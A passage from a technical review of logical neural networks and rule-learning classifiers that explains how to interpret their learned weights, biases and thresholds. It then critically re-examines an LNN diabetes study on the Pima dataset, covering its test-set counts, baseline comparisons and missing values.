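| Adult income | 65.4 | 69 | 22.5 | 80.3 | 2,855 |
| Balance scale, numeric | 57.5 | 94 | 12.1 | 73.9 | 692 |
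| Balance scale, categorical | 53.8 | 72 | 5.1 | 78.8 | 169 |

On tic-tac-toe, the network found exactly the eight winning lines, and on MONK-2 it recovered about half of the 15 true rules. It does badly when no short set of rules exists. For example, a balance scale tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance. This is one line of arithmetic, but expressing it as rules would mean writing out all 625 cases. Few people will work through the income model's 69 rules, each with more than 22 conditions, although the model is readable in principle.

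### Weights that become exact connectives

Leandro uses the term crystallization for pushing the weights to exactly −1, 0 or 1. With a suitable bias, a crystallized neuron matches a Łukasiewicz connective for every input, but a constrained LNN gate keeps its fractional weights, and its behaviour is guaranteed only for clearly true or false inputs. Leandro's networks also have no feature thresholds, because they use the scaled readings directly as truth values.

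The paper compares three ways to get whole-number weights:

- **Levenberg–Marquardt**, an optimiser that also uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, often settles close to whole numbers but offers no guarantee. Extra connections that skip a layer help.
- **Straight-through estimation** rounds the weights in every prediction but updates unrounded copies of them.
- **The proximal method** adds the penalty w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest near ±0.71, along with a penalty on the size of the weights.

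Leandro ran each method ten times on six datasets. Straight-through estimation and the proximal method crystallized in every run. Levenberg–Marquardt crystallized in all ten runs on MONK-3, in six to nine runs on four other datasets, and in none on the breast cancer data.

The accuracy was poor. On MONK-3, a small artificial problem, it averaged 71.4% over ten runs. The best-known result, a two-condition formula with 97.2% accuracy, came from a single run. On heart disease, the three methods averaged 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.0%, compared with 60% for classifying every patient as healthy.

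Leandro also presents a five-feature heart disease formula with 85% accuracy, found in one run of the proximal method. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which all ten proximal runs on that dataset gave the same answer for every patient. The formula is an example of a crystallized network, but it is not evidence that the method reliably finds good ones.

### Expert rules against learned rules

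An expert may leave a feature out of a rule or get a grouping wrong, and training cannot fix either mistake. Learned rules have flaws too, because they reflect the gaps and biases in the data. Some of the income rules that Perreault and colleagues' network learned depend on a person's gender or country of origin. One of its kidney rules is "IF the patient has diabetes, THEN the patient has chronic kidney disease". The rule set containing it classified all 400 patients in the dataset correctly, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. A doctor would reject the rule on reading it, which is a good reason to make rules readable and to check learned ones before trusting them.

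Finding rules by computer saves an expert the time of writing them but takes computation. With eight features, each of which can appear in a rule, appear negated or be left out, there are 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 possible AND rules, even with the cut-offs already fixed. There are about 21.5 million ways to join two of them with an OR. Gradient descent avoids trying them all, but Perreault and colleagues' rounding step still has to check the whole dataset again for every weight, and it improves F1 by only about 1% over rounding the weights at a fixed cut-off.

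Learned rules can also change from one run to the next, whereas only the numbers in an expert's rule can. In one run on tic-tac-toe, the network learned the winning rows and columns but replaced each diagonal rule with "there is no O on this diagonal". That set of rules was also perfectly accurate. The difference is harmless in tic-tac-toe, but two hospitals that trained the same network on the same patients could end up with different explanations of a disease. On the kidney data, five training runs produced a total of 34 rules. Merging and pruning left 11, and 4 of those were enough to classify every patient in the dataset correctly.

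A compromise is to have experts choose the concepts and have a network learn from data how to combine them. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to photographs of skin disease. Dermatologists had labelled 48 visual signs, such as ulcers and crusts. One network learned to mark each sign as present or absent, and layers of AND and OR gates learned rules over the signs. Accuracy fell from 76.0% on familiar data to 73.5% on a separate collection of images, while six rival methods lost between 10 and 14 percentage points. The F1 score fell by 12.5 points, compared with 16 to 19 for the rivals, so the rules transferred better than the rival methods, but not as well as the accuracy suggests.

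In an LNN, the same compromise would be a template whose slots list candidates that an expert considers plausible. Graf and Emami suggest that language models could propose the rules for the LNN to test and refine. Either way, a small template takes little compute to train, so it can be refit many times. With data from a few hundred patients, it makes sense to refit the template on different samples of them and distrust any condition that appears in only some of the fits.

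## Reading the learned weights and thresholds

Training an LNN classifier produces a short list of numbers: a threshold for each condition, a weight for each input to a gate and a bias for each gate. Ranking the features by weight, as readers naturally do, often gives the wrong order of importance, for reasons that follow from the gate's formula.

### What the weights and the bias measure

Riegel and colleagues say that weights express absolute importance, not relative importance, because they don't have to add up to 1. In an AND gate, a weight is the amount the output falls per unit of shortfall in its input. With a weight of 3 on glucose, a drop of 0.1 in the truth value of "glucose is high" lowers the output by 0.3, whatever the weight on BMI. Lu and colleagues instead caption their diagrams as showing the "relative importance of each feature". That would be right for the tailored activation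 function, where only the ratios of the weights matter, but in the gate Lu and colleagues use, the absolute sizes of the weights matter too.

A gate's behavior also depends on its bias, which Riegel and colleagues describe as the difficulty of satisfying the gate. An AND gate subtracts penalties from its bias, so a higher bias allows larger penalties. The example gate from earlier has a bias of 1.4 and weights of 3 on glucose and 1.5 on BMI. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as "diabetes", the gate flags every patient whose penalties add up to at most 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by each weight gives the shortfall that the gate tolerates when the other condition is fully true: 0.3 for glucose and 0.6 for BMI.

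These tolerances describe the yes-or-no decision better than the weights do. Doubling both weights to 6 and 3 and setting the bias to 2.3 changes the steepness of the score, but the tolerances and the flagged patients stay the same. Comparing the weights of two models without their biases can therefore suggest a difference in their decisions where there is none.

From weights printed without a bias, a reader cannot tell whether a gate is AND or OR. For example, before clipping, the worked AND gate computes 3x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 3.1, and the OR gate with the same parameters computes 3x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.4.

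### Contributions to one patient's score

Take the patient whose truth values are 0.9 for "glucose is high" and 0.6 for "BMI is high". The worked gate gives

1.4 − 3 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.5

Glucose has twice the weight of BMI, but BMI lowers this patient's score twice as much as glucose does. An input's contribution depends on the patient's value for it as well as on the model's weight. A doctor explaining this score should therefore point to BMI first.

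The two deductions are measured from a patient who fully meets both conditions, and a different starting point gives a different explanation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) builds this choice into its method, DeepLIFT, which compares each input with a reference value that the user picks and requires the contributions to add up to the change in output. Suppose the reference is a patient with 0.7 on both conditions, who scores 0.05. Compared with that patient, the first patient's glucose adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and BMI subtracts 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, for a total difference of 0.45. Glucose now looks like the main reason for the score. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why the score is below 1 and the second explains why it is higher than the reference patient's.

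### What clipping does to contributions

The split is exact as long as the gate stays in its linear region. The example above reaches the edge of that region. Its penalties add up to 0.9, but a patient who fully meets both conditions scores 1, not 1.4, so the drop to explain is only 0.5. The first 0.4 of penalties doesn't lower the score, and the formula can't be used to tell which feature that 0.4 came from. Carrow and colleagues usually fix the bias at 1 to make their networks easier to read, which removes this margin. A strictly constrained LNN gate always has one, because its bias must be above 1 whenever the truth level α is below 1.

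Clipping at 0 causes more trouble because it can hide a feature's effect. A patient with truth values of 0.3 for glucose and 0 for BMI has penalties of 2.1 and 1.5, and a score of 0. Raising either feature alone to fully true leaves the score at 0, because the other feature's penalty is large enough to keep it there. Raising both takes the score to 1, so changing one feature at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a clipped sum of two inputs, which is a Łukasiewicz OR. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0.

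DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule shrinks the raw costs in proportion until they match the actual drop in output. This is what it does to the worked gate, with a patient who fully meets both conditions as the reference:

| Glucose, BMI | Raw costs | Score | Rescaled costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.15 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| 0.3, 0 | 2.1, 1.5 | 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |

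The rescaled deductions always add up to the total drop in the score, but dividing that drop proportionally is a convention. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of changing the features, would give the last patient 0.5 and 0.5. For a model this small, it may be more honest to report the raw numbers. Glucose subtracted 2.1 and BMI subtracted 1.5 from a starting value of 1.4, so either was enough to make the score 0.

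### Several gates

Lu and colleagues' two most accurate models are an OR of two ANDs. Consider a small model of that kind, "(glucose AND BMI) OR (age AND family history)", with these parameters:

- The first AND is the worked gate.
- The second AND has a bias of 1.4 and weights of 2 and 2.
- The OR has a bias of 1.2, a weight of 1.5 on the first AND and 1.25 on the second.

All three gates satisfy the logical constraints at α = 0.9. For the patient from before, the first AND gives 0.5. The patient's age and family history both have truth values of 0.7, so the second AND gives 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the OR gives −0.2 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.

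A feature lowers the final score by the amount it lowers the AND, multiplied by the weight that the OR puts on that AND. Glucose lowers the score by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, BMI by 0.9, and age and family history by 0.75 each. Weights in different branches are therefore comparable only after this multiplication. If a feature appears in both branches, as insulin does in one of Lu and colleagues' models, the two reductions add up, and the feature has two thresholds.

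When a branch clips to 0, small changes in its features no longer affect its output. A young patient whose second AND is far below 0 would get the same score at 25 as at 30. Carrow and colleagues use this to shorten the explanation for each case. Their program drops the OR branches that are not true and merges repeated conditions, so that "above 20 AND above 30" becomes "above 30". Dropping branches is less safe when they are partly true. In the example, the second branch outputs 0.2, but without it the final score would fall from 0.8 to 0.55.

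The opposite case is a patient who fully meets all four conditions. Each branch alone is enough to bring the OR to 1, so removing any single feature doesn't change the output. An explanation should then list the two branches as sufficient reasons rather than give all four features an importance of 0.

### The link to logistic regression

Inside its linear region, an LNN gate is a weighted sum with non-negative weights. Logistic regression, the standard transparent classifier in medicine, also starts from a weighted sum and then passes it through a sigmoid:

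p = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Ji and colleagues describe the coefficients of a linear model as the sensitivity of its output to each feature, and LNN weights can fairly be described the same way. Both measure the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed.

The worked gate flags a patient when 3x₁ + 1.5x₂ is at least 3.6. A logistic regression on the same two truth values with b₀ = −3.6, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5 gives p ≥ 0.5 for exactly the same patients. Riegel and colleagues suggest that LNNs may outperform logistic regression where a model has to be explainable. Any such advantage in yes-or-no predictions has to come from the thresholds or from combining several gates, because a single gate has the same straight boundary as a logistic regression.

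Thresholds limit how much one reading can compensate for another. In ordinary logistic regression on raw readings, a very high glucose can offset any BMI. With steep thresholds, a truth value stops rising at 1, so a glucose of 190 cannot offset a BMI that is clearly not high. An OR of ANDs also lets the effect of glucose depend on BMI and on whether the other branch already flags the patient, which logistic regression needs extra product terms to do. If the weights are non-negative and the rule contains no NOT, raising the truth value of a condition never lowers the score.

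An advantage of logistic regression is that its coefficients have a standard meaning, which LNN weights lack. If an input has coefficient b, raising it by one unit multiplies the odds of diabetes by eᵇ, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles them. With large slacks and the nearly flat threshold function TL, an LNN gate is little more than a weighted sum of readings with nonnegative weights.

### Where the prediction changes

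A learned threshold looks like the cut-off for a diagnosis, but the prediction usually changes somewhere else. With the steep sigmoid σ(20(f − θ)) and θ = 0.5, a glucose of 99.5 has a truth value of exactly 0.5. The worked gate needs at least 0.7, even from a patient with a very high BMI. To find the reading with a truth value x, solve the sigmoid for f:

f = θ + ln(x / (1 − x)) / 20

For x = 0.7, this gives f = 0.542, or a glucose of 108. The effective cut-off for BMI moves in the opposite direction, from 33.6 to 32.2, because its tolerance is larger and a truth value of 0.4 is enough when glucose is fully true.

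These cut-offs also depend on the other feature. The quickest way to see this is to plot the score against one feature while holding the other at a few different values. In numbers, for the worked gate:

| Glucose | BMI fully true | BMI of 34.9 | BMI of 30.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 130 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
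| 150 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The model flags patients from a glucose of 108 in the first column and 121 in the second, and never in the third, even though all three columns use the same θ of 99.5. An average over the columns would hide these differences, so it is better to plot several curves. The values held fixed for each curve should occur together in real patients, unlike a BMI of 60 with a very thin skin fold.

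### When the rule assumes the wrong direction

Suppose the rule contains "BMI is high", but in the data a high BMI goes with better health. A logistic regression would give BMI a negative coefficient, and a reader would notice. An LNN cannot give the condition a negative weight, so training can at most make it irrelevant. If the gate has slack, training can do this by lowering the weight to 0. Under the strict constraints no weight can fall below 1, so training can only do it by lowering the threshold until everyone meets the condition.

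In an AND gate, a threshold near the bottom of its range probably means that training has switched the condition off, since nearly every patient passes a condition such as "BMI is above 12". It might instead mean that even a low BMI counts towards the disease. In an OR gate, a switched-off condition has a threshold near the top of its range. The test is to flip the feature and train again. If the validation loss falls clearly, the rule used the feature in the wrong direction.

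### Correlated features

BMI and skin-fold thickness both measure body fat. If conditions on the two features had the same truth value x for every patient, the AND gate's penalty would be (w₁ + w₂)(1 − x), so only the sum of the weights would affect the output. Weights of 3 and 1.5, 2.25 and 2.25, or 1.5 and 3 would give identical predictions, and all three pairs satisfy the constraints with a bias of 1.4 and α = 0.9. However, a reader would draw a different conclusion from each pair about which feature matters more. Real features are never perfectly correlated, but the division of weight between them then depends on the few patients for whom the two conditions differ.

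Logistic regression has the same problem, and there it can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. *Basrah Score*, a study of blood tests for anaemia, warns that correlated predictors make the signs and sizes of coefficients fluctuate. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* gives an example from ordinary linear regression on clay pigeon shooters. Years of training had a correlation of 0.65 with competition scores. But age and training were almost perfectly correlated, and when the model included both, the coefficient for training was −2.12. The coefficient for age was 2.87, compared with 1.34 in the model without training.

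An LNN would never produce that −2.12, because its weight for training would stop at the lowest value allowed and the weight for age would adjust. The result is more comfortable to read, but the reader loses a useful warning. A negative coefficient on something that plainly helps is a reason to check for correlation between the inputs, whereas a small positive weight looks like an ordinary finding.

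### Weight on features unrelated to the disease

A feature can have a large weight even when it is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, where x₁ = s + d is the signal plus a disturbance and x₂ = d is the disturbance alone. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1, although x₂ alone carries no information about s. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

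An LNN cannot learn a weight of −1, but it can still give a positive weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. If x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the outcome and x₂ is unrelated to it, the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1. Similarly, if a glucose meter reads too low when the blood contains many red cells, the red cell count should get a positive weight as a correction, even if people with high counts are no more likely to have diabetes.

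Haufe and colleagues also give a more realistic example, a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age and therefore gives it a nonzero weight. They conclude that even simple models, including linear models and decision trees, can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how the data arose.

Under the strict constraints, even a column of random numbers written into the rule would get a weight of at least 1, so its weight would not show that it does nothing, though its threshold might. Logistic regression does not have this cruder version of the problem.

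### Thresholds and weights that can replace each other

With TL, the data may not determine the threshold. For example, a glucose condition in an AND gate could have θ = 0.3 and a weight of 3, or it could have θ = 0.7, a weight of 3.46 and a bias that is higher by 0.50. In clinical units, the first threshold is about 60, which is below the normal range, and the second is about 139, well above the median. Yet before clipping, the outputs of the two versions differ by less than 0.01 for every glucose reading between 80 and 159, and by less than 0.05 anywhere on the scale, so no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two models.

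This follows from TL's formula and is not a published result. A TL threshold therefore should not be quoted as a clinical finding, even if the model predicts well. Steep thresholds do not have this problem, because moving θ from 60 to 139 would change the truth value of most patients from nearly 1 to nearly 0 or the reverse. Logistic regression also avoids it because it has no thresholds and only one number per feature.

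### Causes

The rule "IF glucose is high AND BMI is high, THEN diabetes" describes which patients have the diagnosis, not what causes it. If a high BMI causes diabetes partly by raising glucose, the weight on BMI in a model that already includes glucose reflects only the rest of BMI's effect. A low weight therefore does not mean that lowering BMI would do little good. Similarly, lowering glucose with medication would change the prediction but would not remove the disease. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about treating a symptom.

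Logistic regression has the same limit, and medical statisticians call ignoring it the "Table 2 fallacy." *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the term to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. The mistake is to print all the coefficients of one model in a table and read each as the effect of its variable. Some variables may cause both another variable and the disease, while others may be steps on the way to the disease, so no single set of adjustments suits them all. *Reflection on modern methods* adds that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

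*Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people in which a single regression with every risk factor estimated a lower risk for current smokers than for people who had never smoked. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but readers made one anyway, and it led to some policies. An LNN with the condition "the patient smokes" could not have shown smoking as protective. It would have pushed the weight to its lower limit, which is less obviously wrong but no more accurate about smoking.

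### Refitting the model

The easiest check is to train the same template several times from different random starting values. If the weights differ while the loss stays the same, the data do not determine them. But all these runs use the same patients, so agreement between them shows only that the optimiser is reliable. Training on bootstrap samples as well shows how much the learned values depend on the sample. Each bootstrap sample contains as many patients as the original data, drawn with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.

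*An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification* reports such a check for a regression model of slipped discs. Of 1,000 bootstrap samples, 997 gave usable coefficients. Each coefficient kept its sign in at least 97% of those samples, but the sizes varied widely, and the study warns against reading the coefficients as reliable independent effects. In an LNN, every weight keeps its sign by construction, so a stable sign is not evidence that a weight is reliable. The useful figures are the spread of each weight across samples and how often the weight on glucose exceeds the weight on BMI.

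When LNNs are fitted to bootstrap samples, the minimum and maximum used for scaling should stay fixed. About 37% of bootstrap samples leave out any given patient, and without the patient whose insulin is 846, the insulin scale would shrink and every θ on it would correspond to a different insulin value. It is better to compare curves like those in the glucose table than raw parameters, because very different parameters can produce the same curve.

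### Removing a feature

Removing a condition from a trained model and counting the predictions that change shows what the condition contributes. Removing it means setting its truth value to 1 in an AND gate and to 0 in an OR gate. Setting it to 0 in an AND gate instead tests what happens when every patient fails the condition. For the patient with truth values of 0.9 and 0.6, removing BMI by setting its truth value to 1 raises the score to 1, while setting it to 0 lowers the score to 0.

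The second version of the test retrains the model without the feature. If accuracy stays about the same, other features can replace the missing one, though it may still be relevant. The model might do well without either BMI or skin-fold thickness but not without both, so the test should also remove correlated features together.

Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse even though it has no association with the disease, so a drop in accuracy is only weak evidence of an association. Examining each feature on its own as well can help identify suppressors. If a feature has a high weight but patients with and without diabetes have the same distribution of readings, it is probably correcting another feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a method called Pattern, which relates a fitted linear model to one feature at a time and correctly gives the suppressors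 in their two examples no importance.

### Replacing the model with a crisp rule

When people read an LNN as a rule, they see "glucose > 99.5 AND BMI > 33.6", which leaves out the weights and partial truth. The final check is to run exactly that rule on the same patients and count how many predictions differ from the network's.

Sen and colleagues say the LNN's close ties to Boolean logic allow a "precise interpretation" of its rules. For a strictly constrained gate, this is true when every input is clearly true or clearly false. With the steep sigmoid and α = 0.9, glucose readings between 78 and 121 are neither, a range that includes the median patient. Disagreements between the crisp rule and the worked gate are easy to find with such intermediate inputs. A patient with a glucose of 105 and a BMI of 34.9 satisfies the crisp rule but scores 0 in the gate. Another with a glucose of 150 and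 a BMI of 33 fails the crisp rule but scores 0.57. Using the effective cut-offs of 108 for glucose and 32.2 for BMI would resolve both disagreements, but not all others.

If training relaxed the constraints, one gate can represent several rules. Take a gate with a bias of 1.4, a weight of 3 on glucose and weights of 0.5 on BMI, age and family history. With a cut-off of 0.5, the penalties for unmet conditions can total at most 0.9, so the gate flags a patient with high glucose who misses at most one of the other conditions. The gate therefore means "glucose AND at least two of the other three", which takes three ordinary rules to write out. A rule that requires all four conditions is too strict, and one that drops the three low-weight conditions is too loose.

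*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* measures the effect of this mistake in a related kind of rule network. The older translation method deletes conditions with small weights and treats the rest as equal. On ten datasets, it lowered the F1 score by between 0.03 and 0.32. Splitting each AND neuron into all the rules it stands for reduced the drop to between 0.003 and 0.043, and did better on nine of the ten. The older method's largest drop, 0.316 on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, shrank to 0.029. The time needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of conditions in a neuron, but six conditions have only 64 combinations. The splitting is exact only for true-or-false inputs, so anyone translating a model with learned thresholds still needs to count the predictions that change.

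Leandro uses a different measure of how well a formula matches a neuron, λ = exp(−E), where E is the average absolute difference between their outputs over a grid of inputs. A λ of 1 means a perfect match. Compared with the plain Łukasiewicz AND, the worked gate has a λ of 1 on inputs of 0 and 1, and 0.93 if the grid also includes 0.5. λ measures how similar the two functions are in general, but it gives equal weight to input combinations that no patient has, so for a classifier the number of changed predictions is more informative.

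The count of changed predictions should separate the two kinds of change, since missing a patient with diabetes and flagging a healthy one have different consequences. If few predictions change and accuracy holds up on new patients, the crisp rule can replace the network, and nobody needs to interpret the weights. If many change, the rule printed from the network doesn't accurately describe how it makes predictions.

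## A diabetes classifier examined

Lu and colleagues posted their diabetes study in 2024 and published it in 2025. They describe it as one of the first attempts at diagnosis with networks that combine logic and learning, and report that their LNNs outperform standard classifiers. The study is small enough to check by hand, mostly from its tables.

### The patients

The data describe 768 women of Pima heritage, all at least 21 years old, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. The Pima are a Native American people with a very high rate of diabetes. The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, 1990) lists eight features for each woman: number of pregnancies, glucose and insulin two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, skin-fold thickness on the upper arm, BMI, the diabetes pedigree function (the family-history score)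 and age.

A woman counts as diabetic if her two-hour glucose reached 200 at any survey examination or if a doctor found the disease during routine care. The highest glucose reading in the data is 199, so no recorded reading meets the glucose criterion. The label must therefore refer mostly to diagnoses made at another time. Sirocchi and Montagna's *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) describes it as a diagnosis within five years. A model trained on these data is therefore forecasting diabetes, although Lu and colleagues present the task as detecting existing disease.

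The paper gives the class sizes as 258 women with diabetes and 500 without, which add up to 758. The original file has 268 with diabetes, so 258 is probably a typing error. A random split put 614 women (80%) in the training set and 154 (20%) in the test set.

### The five rules

Lu and colleagues wrote five rules before training. Below, "glucose" is short for "glucose is above its threshold", and likewise for the other features.

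- **Glucose–BMI:** glucose AND BMI
- **Family–insulin:** family history AND insulin AND age
- **Balanced:** (family history AND age) OR (pregnancies AND glucose AND blood pressure) OR (skin fold AND insulin AND BMI)
- **Multi-pathway:** (family history AND age) OR (glucose AND insulin AND BMI AND skin fold AND blood pressure AND pregnancies)
- **Comprehensive:** (glucose AND insulin AND BMI AND pregnancies) OR (family history AND insulin)

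Every condition uses TL, the very smooth threshold function, and training minimises cross-entropy.

The five baselines are logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates the classes with the widest possible margin), a random forest, k-nearest neighbours (which assigns the majority label of the most similar patients) and naive Bayes (which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence). The paper says all five were selected for their interpretability, but elsewhere it calls support vector machines and random forests hard to interpret. A single decision tree or a plain rule with fixed cut-offs would have been a more natural comparison for a model promoted as readable.

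### The results

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.2 | 72.8 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 0.8262 |
| Support vector machine | 76.7 | 71.5 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 0.8315 |
| Random forest | 77.0 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 0.8342 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 0.7659 |
| Naive Bayes | 75.4 | 66.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 0.8140 |
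| LNN, glucose–BMI | 73.4 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 49.4 | 0.8035 |
| LNN, family–insulin | 64.9 | 66.7 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 0.6509 |
| LNN, balanced | 79.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 0.8257 |
| LNN, multi-pathway | 80.5 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 0.8457 |
| LNN, comprehensive | 80.5 | 87.9 | 52.7 | 65.9 | 0.8399 |

The balanced, multi-pathway and comprehensive models beat every baseline on accuracy. The multi-pathway and comprehensive models also beat every baseline on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, but the balanced model scores slightly below logistic regression.

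The test set has 154 patients, so each LNN score must correspond to whole numbers of women. An accuracy of 80.52%, for example, means that 124 of the 154 were classified correctly. The counts below are reconstructed from accuracy, precision and recall, and are not published figures. The scores for all five models are consistent with the same test set of 55 women with diabetes and 99 without.

| LNN | Flagged | Of these, with diabetes | Diabetic women missed | Correct, of 154 |
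|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose–BMI | 26 | 20 | 35 | 113 |
| Family–insulin | 3 | 2 | 53 | 100 |
| Balanced | 37 | 30 | 25 | 122 |
| Multi-pathway | 41 | 33 | 22 | 124 |
| Comprehensive | 33 | 29 | 26 | 124 |

The two best models tie because the comprehensive model raises four fewer false alarms than the multi-pathway model but misses four more women with diabetes. The multi-pathway model is probably better for screening.

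### Why one rule found 2 of 55 cases

The family–insulin model classifies 100 women correctly, one more than a model that flags nobody. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of joining three conditions with AND. That plausibly explains the recall, but not the AUC of 0.65, which does not depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have found more of the 55 cases but also raised many false alarms.

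The ranking is poor mainly because the rule leaves out glucose and BMI. The model with only those two features has an AUC of 0.80. Insulin and age are weak substitutes. *Optimizing diabetes classification with a machine learning-based framework* reports a logistic regression on the same eight features with p-values of 0.69 for insulin and 0.18 for age, so neither clearly adds anything once the model includes the other features.

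Scaling makes the recall worse because most women have scaled values near the minimum on all three features. With every θ at 0.5, a woman at the median of all three gets truth values of 0.05 for family history, 0.01 for insulin and 0.05 for age. With weights of 1, the AND gate subtracts 2.88 from its bias for her.

The first woman in the file, for example, was 50, had a family-history score of 0.627 (the median is 0.3725) and a glucose of 148, and is in the diabetic group. The rule does not use her glucose value. Her insulin entry is 0, so the gate subtracts the full weight of the insulin condition, whatever that condition's threshold.

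The same model suggests that training did not strictly enforce the logical constraints, which the paper states as hard inequalities without saying how it enforced them. A gate that obeys them outputs 0 once its shortfalls add up to 1. With three TL inputs, a nonzero output therefore requires a scaled reading of at least 0.78 on every feature. Under min–max scaling, this means an insulin above 660 and an age of at least 68. Only three women had insulin that high, and they were 59, 31 and 23. A strictly constrained gate would have given all 768 women a score of 0, resulting in an AUC of exactly 0.5.

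The actual model flagged three women and had an AUC of 0.65. So unless the scaling was very different, training must have loosened the constraints, perhaps by allowing slack as Jiang and colleagues' system does.

### What adding OR changed

The three models with an OR found 29 to 33 of the 55 cases, compared with 20 for the glucose–BMI model. Lu and colleagues credit the OR, which lets a woman qualify in more than one way. This is plausible, but the models with an OR also use more features, five to eight rather than two or three. To isolate the effect of the OR, someone would have to combine the same features in a single AND, or in a logistic regression trained on the same 154 patients.

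Part of the gain in recall, from 36% to 60%, also comes from flagging more women. The multi-pathway model flagged 41, and glucose–BMI flagged 26. The AUC, which doesn't depend on how many women are flagged, rose much less, from 0.80 to 0.85.

What would a real alternative route to a diagnosis look like in these data? Sirocchi and Montagna trained an ordinary neural network that also contained two clinical rules, then used a decision tree to turn its behaviour into six crisp rules. The main one flags women with glucose above 121.5 and BMI above 29.1. It covers 262 women, of whom 168 have diabetes (64%). Two of the alternatives look like this:

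- Glucose above 121.5, lower BMI, age above 30.5: 44 women, 18 with diabetes (41%).
- Glucose of 121.5 or less, BMI above 40.75: 33 women, 12 with diabetes (36%).

Either alternative finds extra cases, but more than half of the women it flags are healthy, so adding it with an OR raises recall and lowers precision. In the LNNs, however, recall rose and precision also rose slightly. That would be odd for a list of crisp alternatives, but it is normal for a weighted sum given more features. Loosely constrained gates with TL inputs are close to weighted sums, so the improvement may come more from the extra features than from the logic, though the published figures aren't enough to tell.

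### Do the LNNs beat the baselines?

The LNN scores are consistent with a single test set of 154 women, but the baseline scores are not. Random forest's accuracy of 0.7695 would mean 118.5 correct predictions out of 154, and none of the other four baseline scores corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions either.

However, 0.7695 corresponds to 591 women out of 768. The scores for logistic regression, the support vector machine and naive Bayes also match whole numbers out of 768, and the score for k-nearest neighbours is off by one in the last decimal place. Cross-validation would produce this pattern. It splits the data into several parts, tests on each part a model trained on the others, and averages the scores. Slight differences in the sizes of the parts could account for the k-nearest neighbours discrepancy. An average over ten random test sets of 154 would also fit.

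The F1 scores support the same conclusion. For every LNN, the published F1 matches the value calculated from the published precision and recall. For all five baselines, the published F1 is slightly below the calculated value, as happens when each measure is an average over several test sets. Logistic regression, for example, has a precision of 0.7283 and a recall of 0.5121, which give an F1 of 0.601, but the table lists 0.598.

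This is an inference from the published figures, since the paper describes only the single 80/20 split. If it is right, the table compares LNNs tested on one set of patients with baselines averaged over many sets. That one set may have been easier or harder than average, and the table doesn't show which.

The best LNNs are only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than random forest, a difference of five or six patients out of 154. With a test set of this size, an accuracy of 80.5% has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 86%. The accuracies of four of the five baselines fall inside that interval. The multi-pathway model's AUC is 0.012 higher than random forest's, about a third of the standard error (0.036 by the Hanley–McNeil formula).

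Testing both models on the same women would give a more precise comparison, because only the patients on whom the models disagreed would matter. Suppose they disagreed on 20 patients and the LNN was right about 13. If the two models were equally accurate, the LNN would be right about 13 or more of the 20 around one time in eight, so even this result would be weak evidence that the LNN is more accurate.

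Lu and colleagues tested five rules on the same 154 patients and drew attention to the two that did best. The best of several scores tends to be partly luck, and they mention no separate validation set for choosing between the rules. The evidence supports saying that the LNNs did about as well as a random forest, but not that they outperformed it.

### Zeros that stand for missing values

The published statistics include a minimum of 0 for glucose, blood pressure, skin fold, insulin and BMI. These zeros stand for missing measurements, although the original description of the file says that it has none. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation for a copy of the data in the R programming language, notes the error and offers a corrected version. Sirocchi and Montagna give the shares of missing values, which convert to these counts:

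| Feature | Missing | Share of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 374 | 48.7% |
| Skin fold | 227 | 29.6% |
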